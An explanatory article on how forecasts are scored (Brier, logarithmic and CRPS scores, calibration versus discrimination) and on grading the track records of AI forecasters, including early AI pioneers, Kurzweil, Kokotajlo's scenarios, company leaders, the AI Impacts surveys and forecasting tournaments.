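# Calibration and track records in judging AI forecasters and pundits

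## How is a forecast scored, and why ask this of people who predict AI?

AI forecasters try to predict what AI systems will be able to do, when they will do it, and how that will affect everyone else. Researchers, company leaders and writers all make such forecasts, and they disagree by decades. A reader who cannot check their arguments still has to decide whom to believe. One proposal is to treat them like weather forecasters. They would give each prediction a probability, a date and a test that settles it, and readers would trust them according to how a large number of these predictions turn out. People most often check such a track record for calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

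In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) argues that to earn a forecaster's prestige, people must register their predictions beforehand, word them so clearly that everyone agrees whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck or cherry-picking. Jotto999 makes this demand of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. The post imagines a financial pundit who keeps saying that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can know when, and takes credit every time the market falls.

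Judging calibration takes more forecasts than one might think. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten independent events has about a 15% chance of seeing five or fewer happen and looking overconfident. With a hundred such events, the chance that fifty or fewer happen is below one in ten thousand.

### Brier's rule

Meteorologists met the problem first. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried about forecasters who play the scoring system. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a forecaster often finds it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. His remedy was to ask for probabilities and to score the squared distance between each probability and the outcome. For yes-or-no events the Brier score, in its usual modern form, is

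$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, saying 50% every time earns 0.25, and being certain and wrong every time earns 1. Brier's original formula adds the squared error on "rain" to the squared error on "no rain", which doubles every figure, and some of the literature on forecasting tournaments still uses that 0-to-2 scale.

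This rule penalizes confident errors more than cautious ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock recalled in a Knowledge at Wharton interview (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning in 2016, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. All of them favored the losing candidate, but the penalty is 0.49 for a forecast of 70% and 0.96 for a forecast of 98%.

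Why square the gap? Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability $q$ and states $p$. The score the forecaster should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster has no control over the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when $p = q$, so reporting a true belief gives the best expected score. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. If we scored the gap without squaring it, the same person would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, and would do better to exaggerate. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this property essential and use a set of weather forecasts to show the problems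 that intuitively appealing but improper rules can cause.

### Calibration and discrimination

Brier also sorted 85 rain forecasts by the probability stated and compared each group with how often it rained. It rained half the time when forecasters said 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they said less than 20%. Plotting the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side gives a calibration curve. Perfect calibration follows the diagonal, but these forecasters' curve was below it throughout because they overestimated the chance of rain.

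Calibration alone is a low bar, though. Take ten events, four of which happen. Forecaster A says 40% every time, and scores

$$\frac{4(0.4-1)^2 + 6(0.4-0)^2}{10} = 0.24.$$

Forecaster B says 80% for five of the events, four of which happen, and 0% for the other five, none of which do:

$$\frac{4(0.8-1)^2 + 1(0.8-0)^2 + 5(0-0)^2}{10} = 0.08.$$

Forecasters A and B are both perfectly calibrated, since events A gave 40% happened 40% of the time and events B gave 80% happened 80% of the time. Only B has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who answers "about 40%" to every question about next year's AI systems could be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which events are more likely.

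A little algebra separates the two qualities. Let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts at probability $p_k$, $\bar{o}_k$ the share of those events that happened, and $\bar{o}$ the share of all $N$ events that happened. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2 - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2.$$

The first term depends only on the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. The second measures miscalibration, and the third measures discrimination and is subtracted. A and B have the same base-rate term, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and neither is miscalibrated. A's discrimination term is zero, so A's score is 0.24. The frequency in each of B's two groups differs from the overall 40% by 40 points, so B's discrimination term is 0.4² = 0.16 and B's score is 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08.

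### The logarithmic score and the CRPS

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0, and worse forecasts get increasingly negative scores, with no lower limit (some authors flip the sign). The two rules treat unlikely events differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 2% and another gave it 8%, their Brier scores are 0.96 and 0.85, which are both poor and fairly close. Their logarithmic scores are further apart, at −3.91 and −2.53. A forecaster who gave the event 0% scores minus infinity, and no other forecasts can raise their average. B's five forecasts of 0% above avoided this only because none of those events happened.

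The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two events both happen. Forecaster C gave them 2% and 90%, and forecaster D gave them 8% and 60%. C has the better average Brier score, 0.49 against 0.50, while D has the better average logarithmic score, −1.52 against −2.01. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many observations, so whoever runs the contest has to choose a rule that suits its purpose. They also note that two public forecasting sites use different rules: Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice matters for AI because much of the argument is about whether a drastic event deserves a probability of 1% or 10%.

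Many AI questions ask for a date or a number: when will a system pass some test, or how high will the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for AI systems) be next December? Here the forecaster gives a whole probability distribution, and the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\, dx.$$

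$F(x)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome no greater than $x$, $y is the actual outcome, and the bracketed indicator is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. In effect, the CRPS adds up the squared errors of the forecaster's answers to "will it have happened by $x$?" for every possible $x$. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive at the start of 2030 or the start of 2034, and it arrives at the start of 2030. For the next four years, the forecaster's probability that it has arrived is 0.5 when the correct answer is 1, so the CRPS is 4 × 0.25 = 1 year. Someone who was certain it would arrive at the start of 2032 missed by two years and scores 2. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains that the CRPS is sensitive to how far the entire distribution lies from the observed value. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability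 density at that value.

### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

Tetlock began scoring political pundits after concluding, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007), that partisans of every persuasion were prone to bouts of "ideologically induced insanity". Over almost two decades he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review by Collins, explains that for each question the experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock then scored the experts separately on calibration and discrimination.

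The experts did badly, and events to which they gave 90% happened about 70% of the time. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Qualifications and access to classified information made no difference, but style of thinking did. "Hedgehogs", who fit everything to one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who draw on many sources and often say "however". Hedgehogs also make better television. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the pundits the media prefer are on average worse forecasters than their duller colleagues, so we cannot take a pundit's prominence as evidence of accuracy.

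The popular summary, that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, overstates the result. Collins relays an objection by the economist Bryan Caplan that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, which makes random guessing look better than it is. Experts had no chance to show their knowledge by rejecting absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent. Berkeley undergraduates answering the same sort of questions did far worse than the experts. The comparison with simple extrapolation is harder to dismiss.

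The best argument for writing predictions down is how the experts behaved once they knew the outcomes. Many remembered giving the eventual outcome a higher probability than they had. Others said that they had nearly been right, or that their error was the prudent one to make. They almost never extended that first defence to their opponents. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these defences, and the hedgehogs still scored worse.

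*Expert Political Judgment* left open whether anyone was reliably good at forecasting. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won them. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report on over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions. Each year the project named the top 2% "superforecasters". If their success had been luck, they should have slid back towards the average, and mostly they did not. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that across all forecasters one year's performance correlated with the next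 at 0.65. Trusting people by their record makes sense only if accuracy is a lasting trait. The tournaments are good evidence that it is, for questions about world politics that mostly closed within a year.

### Bets and public records

Few customers seem to want such records. The economist Robin Hanson, in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), reported that firms usually accepted his claim that internal betting markets would forecast their sales and deadlines cheaply and well, but turned him down anyway. He thinks people go to pundits for things other than accuracy, such as entertainment and association with someone impressive. His remedy was to make betting respectable, and to make it shameful to disagree in public and then refuse to bet. Two people who bet have to define their disagreement clearly enough to settle it, and the payment leaves a record of who was right.

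When the election forecaster Nate Silver offered a critic a bet on Barack Obama's re-election, the *New York Times*'s public editor objected. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver on Marginal Revolution under the slogan *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). Caplan went further on Econlib (2017). He argued that ranking people by accuracy is "vital" because no one has time to hear more than a fraction of the talking heads or can remember their arguments. Pundits who will not bet, he argued, deserve the attention we would give a self-declared tennis champion who has never played a public match.

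One might reply that this seems too strong as a rule for ignoring people. Tetlock's own view is milder. He told Knowledge at Wharton that experts forecast poorly but are good at posing questions and imagining possible futures. A bet by itself is also weak evidence, because at even odds it shows only that one party puts the probability above 50% and the other below. Jotto999's demand for many numerical forecasts applies to bettors too.

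The rationalist community, a loose network of people who write about reasoning and AI on blogs and on the forum LessWrong, took up both betting and scored predictions. Scott Alexander, one of its best-known writers, copied out his favourite findings from Tetlock's later book in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*. One was that an hour's reading on basic concepts improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a whole tournament year. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, so Jotto999, posting there in 2022, was holding him to a standard that many of the forum's readers already accepted. In an academic version of the idea, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that rival schools of thought negotiate bets with their reputations as the stake, and keep scorecards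 to encourage the losers to honour them.

### Comparing scores, and predictions that have none

Ranking forecasters by Brier score works only if they answered the same questions at about the same time. A forecaster who knows only the base rate $b$, and states it every time, scores $b(1-b)$. That is 0.09 on a set of questions where one event in ten happens, and 0.25 on a set where half do. So a score of 0.09 on the first set may reflect no skill, while 0.18 on the second would reflect a good deal.

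Scores also depend on how far ahead a forecast is made. Gardner and Tetlock count weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals, but say that forecasts more than a week ahead are no better than a coin flip. A forecaster who answers the day before a question closes has an easier job than one who answered a year earlier. The choice of questions matters too. According to Kokotajlo, IARPA chose questions for its tournament that had a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%. A pundit who pads a list with near-certainties will get a lower (better) score than the tournament's forecasters without being any better at forecasting. When two people have answered different questions, each can still be compared with the score they would have got by always forecasting the base rate for their own set. A's 0.24 is no improvement on that score, while B's 0.08 is two thirds lower. This comparison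 corrects for differences in base rates, but not for one set of questions closing sooner or being harder in other ways.

Some predictions are too vague to score. Mellers and colleagues report that when the US joint chiefs of staff were asked in 1961 about the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, they thought the odds of success were about 30% but wrote that it had "a fair chance". President Kennedy apparently took this to mean better odds. "AI will soon transform work" is even harder to score, since it gives no probability $p$, and without a date or threshold people can't agree on the outcome $o$. If offices look much the same in 2030, the person who made the prediction can say that "soon" meant 2040, or that the transformation is under way and the critics have missed it.

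One could rewrite it as "The official US unemployment rate will exceed 8% in some month before January 2030; probability 15%." Anyone could then resolve the claim (settle it under criteria fixed beforehand), but it would be narrower, and a recession unrelated to AI could make it come true. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) stress that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and unambiguous to be of value. AI has had a few such targets. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. But the most common target has been something like high-level machine intelligence, the survey term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues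 found no metric for progress towards it. Another problem is that older predictions often lack probabilities. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave only dates for his, so a grader can count the hits and misses but can't calculate a Brier score.

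## What happens when AI pioneers, Kurzweil and current pundits are graded?

Graders of famous AI predictions mostly have to count hits and misses after the fact. The resulting percentages depend heavily on who does the grading, and Ray Kurzweil's range from 7% to 86%.

### The pioneers

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that within about fifty years, an average questioner would mistake a computer for a person at least 30% of the time after a five-minute typed conversation. No program managed this by 2000, but language models did roughly 25 years later.

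Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, set shorter deadlines. In a 1958 list, reproduced in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, they predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics would value. By 1968 none of this had happened. In the early 1980s, according to *ComputerChess History*, only the best computers had reached master level, and no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. The theorem is harder to date because Simon and Newell didn't say what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years, but a mathematician might reasonably require a more famous result.

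Simon also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." People usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The prediction failed whichever date is right. In context, though, Simon was not quite predicting high-level machine intelligence, because he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical surroundings and in face-to-face services, and therefore still have jobs in 1980.

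Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but thirty years later it still wasn't. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article, which also got Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

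In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date back and expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His 1965 forecast that such a machine was "more probable than not" before the end of the century is one of the few early forecasts that can be roughly scored. If he meant 51%, his Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

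Muehlhauser concludes that some, but not all, of the earliest AI researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. The earliest survey he found, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said it would take longer. So nearly three quarters disagreed with a deadline like Simon's. Some of the early enthusiasm had probably worn off by 1972, but the field's reputation for overconfidence still seems to be based largely on its most quotable members.

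In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analyzed a database of 257 published AI predictions instead of relying on quotations. They assigned a single median date to each of the 95 predictions that gave a timeline for human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

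It is easy to read too much into the finding about experts. Many of the experts' predictions weren't yet due, and predictions that resemble failed ones may still come true. In 2010, "15 to 25 years" meant 2025 to 2035, which now looks like a respectable guess. The sample was also lopsided, because the database appears to count the 1972 survey of 67 mostly cautious computer scientists as one prediction, with no more weight than a single enthusiast's. Muehlhauser found a similar problem in a collection of individual forecasts, where about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012.

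### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil offers far more material, because he wrote down well over a hundred dated predictions. Some were clear successes, such as his prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail that *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes it as one of five case studies.

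Of 147 of his own predictions, Kurzweil graded 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, or 86% in total. Volunteers who rated the book's predictions on a five-point scale from "true" to "false" were less impressed, and a blogger who checked Wikipedia's list of his predictions was much less impressed.

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 of his own choosing | 86% correct or essentially correct |
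| Nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| A separate volunteer group | From the same 172 | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| 34 volunteers | 105 about 2019 | About a quarter true or weakly true, more than half plainly false |
| One blogger | Wikipedia's list | 7% correct |

Much of the gap comes from wording. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. Most people would count a phone, a laptop and perhaps a music player, and mark this false. Kurzweil replied that processors were starting to contain two, four or eight computers each, so the total would pass a dozen "very soon", and that a dozen was arguably typical already. He was counting each core of a chip as a computer, though people did not use the word that way in 1999 or 2009. He also maintained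 that the predictions marked wrong were not all wrong.

Kurzweil also predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were widely used by then, but genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection) were not. A grader who requires both halves to be true would mark the prediction false, while a more generous one would say that Kurzweil got the important half right when few people would have predicted it. His forecasts about software have generally held up better than those about hardware and biology, such as computer chips made of carbon nanotubes. This difference matters when using his record to judge his views on AI.

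Graders also have to decide how to score a prediction that comes true late. Kurzweil's own scheme allows a delay of a year or two. Some readers have suggested that his predictions for 2009 had largely come true by 2019. If so, he was either ten years too early or right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed by a factor of two. The first interpretation would move his 2029 predictions to 2039, and the second would move them to about 2059. Sometimes a late success has little to do with the forecaster's reasoning. The prediction that most teaching would take place remotely was false in 2019 and true in 2020 because of a pandemic.

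The choice of items matters just as much. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers' list split this into two predictions, the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% on roads even though the change he predicted didn't happen. He would have scored zero if the volunteers had graded the sentence as one prediction. Related predictions also tend to fail together, as his many predictions about virtual reality did, so there are fewer independent tests than predictions.

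The volunteers' figures deserve more weight than Kurzweil's own, since the volunteers had no reputation at stake and did not choose the items. But nobody checked how well they knew the technology of the day, and people who have never heard of a product will tend to mark its prediction false. The volunteers also disagreed with one another. Their ratings of the 2019 statements had an average standard deviation of 0.97 points on the five-point scale, where an even split between "true" and "false" would give 2. The lack of a baseline for any of these percentages is a bigger problem. A 42% hit rate might be excellent for bold predictions made ten years ahead and poor for safe ones. Finding out would have required asking other people in 1999 which of Kurzweil's predictions they believed.

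### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has become the most closely graded current AI forecaster. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story describing each year from 2022 to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said "He got it all right", then listed exceptions. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024, and AI mastered the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than in the story.

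A more systematic attempt, *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), took 35 statements from the sections on 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 entirely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share that was entirely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. He marked the claim that hype would begin to fade in 2024 as wrong, but a reader replied that the claim had seemed "completely on the money". He also rated each statement's difficulty, from already common knowledge up to prescient, which partly solves the problem of Kurzweil's local roads. All the statements he judged wrong were at least somewhat speculative.

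Kokotajlo reviewed the essay with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen that developers would turn from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering, and that AI assistants would arrive around 2026. He admitted that he had overestimated how quickly new chip factories would open and had "basically missed" on AI propaganda, which he expected to split the internet into partisan camps. When asked how much this record should persuade people of his later forecasts, he said, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." A reader might discount it a little further, since many people have written about the future of AI and this essay became famous partly because it came out well.

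That objection has less force against *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, because it was widely read before anyone knew how it would fare. The scenario leads to superhuman AI in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared its figures with events and estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario, rather than marking each prediction right or wrong. The scenario predicted that the best score on a coding benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Overall, progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

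This method gives late predictions partial credit, with less credit for longer delays. That seems fairer than counting them as flat misses, but the grader still has to make many choices. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead of over categories gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred the lower, category-based figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times the forecast when compared with a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but 0.66 times when compared with the graph they published, which contained an error. They also found most of the qualitative predictions on pace, but conceded that a long passage on how companies train their models had already been true when they wrote it.

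In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall figure to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

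This supports the original scenario but counts against its authors' later forecasts. They had lengthened their timelines during 2025, and in August 2026 even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92. But the estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Even if the speed-up is real, it doesn't test the scenario's most dramatic predictions, which are about what happens afterward.

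### Company leaders and sceptics

Most pundits make single remarks rather than scenarios. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest of these remarks. By September it had logged eleven and settled five, one of which was a hit.

One of the four misses belongs to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The ledger's test was whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. It had not. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The remark was plainly bad career advice, but a head count doesn't settle whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists, which is what Hinton predicted. AI Forecast Ledger's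 *The Wire* (2026) relays a later report that AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them.

The other misses are more recent. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Grading that claim requires deciding what "smarter" means for a system that excels at some tasks and fails at others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The grade depends on whether that means all code written anywhere or only the code at Anthropic, since the two would reach 90% at very different dates. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and the ledger lists this as missed too. Yet AI Futures Project rated a very similar passage in *AI 2027*, about coding agents working more like employees in 2025, as "fairly accurate".

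The single hit credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which a Google DeepMind system did with 35 points out of 42. The prediction comes from a public disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano put it below 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but at 16% he would still have a Brier score of 0.71. A ledger of hits and misses can't show that he gave the better forecast without saying the event was likely.

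Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches nearly the opposite verdict on company leaders. Looking back over 18 months, he finds that most forecasters, himself included, expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". By that standard, Amodei's forecast had until September 2026 to come true, whereas the ledger's deadline was the end of 2025.

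Todd also gives an example of a sceptic's error. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast rapid progress by AI in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, so his Brier score on it is 0.86. Marcus gave no probability, so he can't be scored, though "pure fantasy" doesn't suggest one above 7%.

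Both verdicts depend on which claims the grader picks. A collection of attention-grabbing predictions will lean towards extreme ones, and those with the nearest deadlines settle first. Todd's window covers a period when AI sped up, which makes anyone who was bullish look better, and it leaves out Hinton's prediction about radiologists. A remark like Marcus's gets quoted because it was wrong, while sceptics who correctly doubted some product launch are forgotten. Five settled claims are also a very small sample, since a pundit who is right half the time has a 19% chance of getting one or none right out of five.

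How strictly forecasts are graded can matter as much as which ones are selected. Three of the ledger's six open forecasts are "on track", including one that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029, the date Kurzweil has long given. Counting those three as successes would raise the record from one in five to four in eight. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four open or too early to grade. The essay scores three out of four if on-track predictions count as correct, but zero out of one if only settled predictions count. The annual *State of AI Report* has an explicit rule that a prediction with several conditions is right only if all of them are met. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that under this rule last year's ten predictions received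 two hits, five partial hits and three misses. A lenient grader could have counted the partial hits and given seven out of ten. Lee also points out that the report's latest list ends with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI (artificial general intelligence), so next year's grader will have to choose a meaning after seeing what happened.

A few people now attach probabilities to their predictions. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten forecasts its author made about what AI would not manage by the end of the year. One gave an 80% chance that no general-purpose model would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old. By August the author had judged it wrong, which gives it a Brier score of 0.64. Ten forecasts is a small sample, but most pundits have offered no such forecasts. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma,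 Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

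## How accurate have expert surveys, Metaculus and tournaments been on AI?

Surveys, forecasting sites and tournaments provide much of what pundits leave out, because many people answer the same questions, usually with probabilities, before anyone knows the outcome. On AI, these forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, and they recently underestimated progress in mathematics by decades. They have sometimes made overestimates too, particularly about robots and public concern about AI.

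### The AI Impacts surveys

The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The surveys are best known for their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which nobody can score yet. Grace also asked about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. For each task, researchers said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

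Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 answers six and a half years later. He used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, to allow a year for a lab to do the work. By his count ten tasks had been achieved, and the median forecasts implied about nine. The Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to about 0.27 if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. So the researchers seem to have got the overall pace about right.

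They did less well at predicting which tasks would be achieved. Ten of the 32 tasks (31%) had been, and someone who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known that figure in 2016. Levermore's method was also hard on the researchers because he rounded their forecasts down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he counted it as 10%. Six of the 24 tasks he counted as 10% had been achieved, as had three of the seven at 50%. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks would be achieved first. But he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

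Alexander graded the same list in June 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted the same ten tasks as achieved and added the history essay. The researchers' 50% dates were too early for six tasks and too late for another six, which is a good balance. Only one task fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. Alexander called the accuracy "mind-boggling".

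He then looked at the 2022 survey, which had nearly the same questions but mostly different respondents. AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the median forecast and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. AI had already achieved some of them before the survey. For example, a program called Pluribus beat poker champions in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved, and concluded that they had misunderstood the question. That can't explain their forecasts for the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

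Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but not impossible problem, and would choose the same number whenever they were asked. If so, their predicted dates should have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. If they were predicting fixed dates and had learned nothing new, the dates shouldn't have moved at all. The median change was three years. This suggests the 2016 group may have been partly lucky with the timing of the breakthroughs. ChatGPT accounts for half of Levermore's ten achievements. If it had come out a year later, he would probably have counted five instead of the nine expected, and the researchers would have looked too optimistic.

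Question wording also affects the answers. Researchers in 2016 said AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song in ten years. When Grace instead asked for the probability that this would happen within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. Levermore scored only the first kind of answer, which gives a date for a set probability. In a sample of ten tasks, he found that asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and the same forecasts for three. The gap was much larger for human-level AI. The 2016 respondents gave a median of 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for every occupation.

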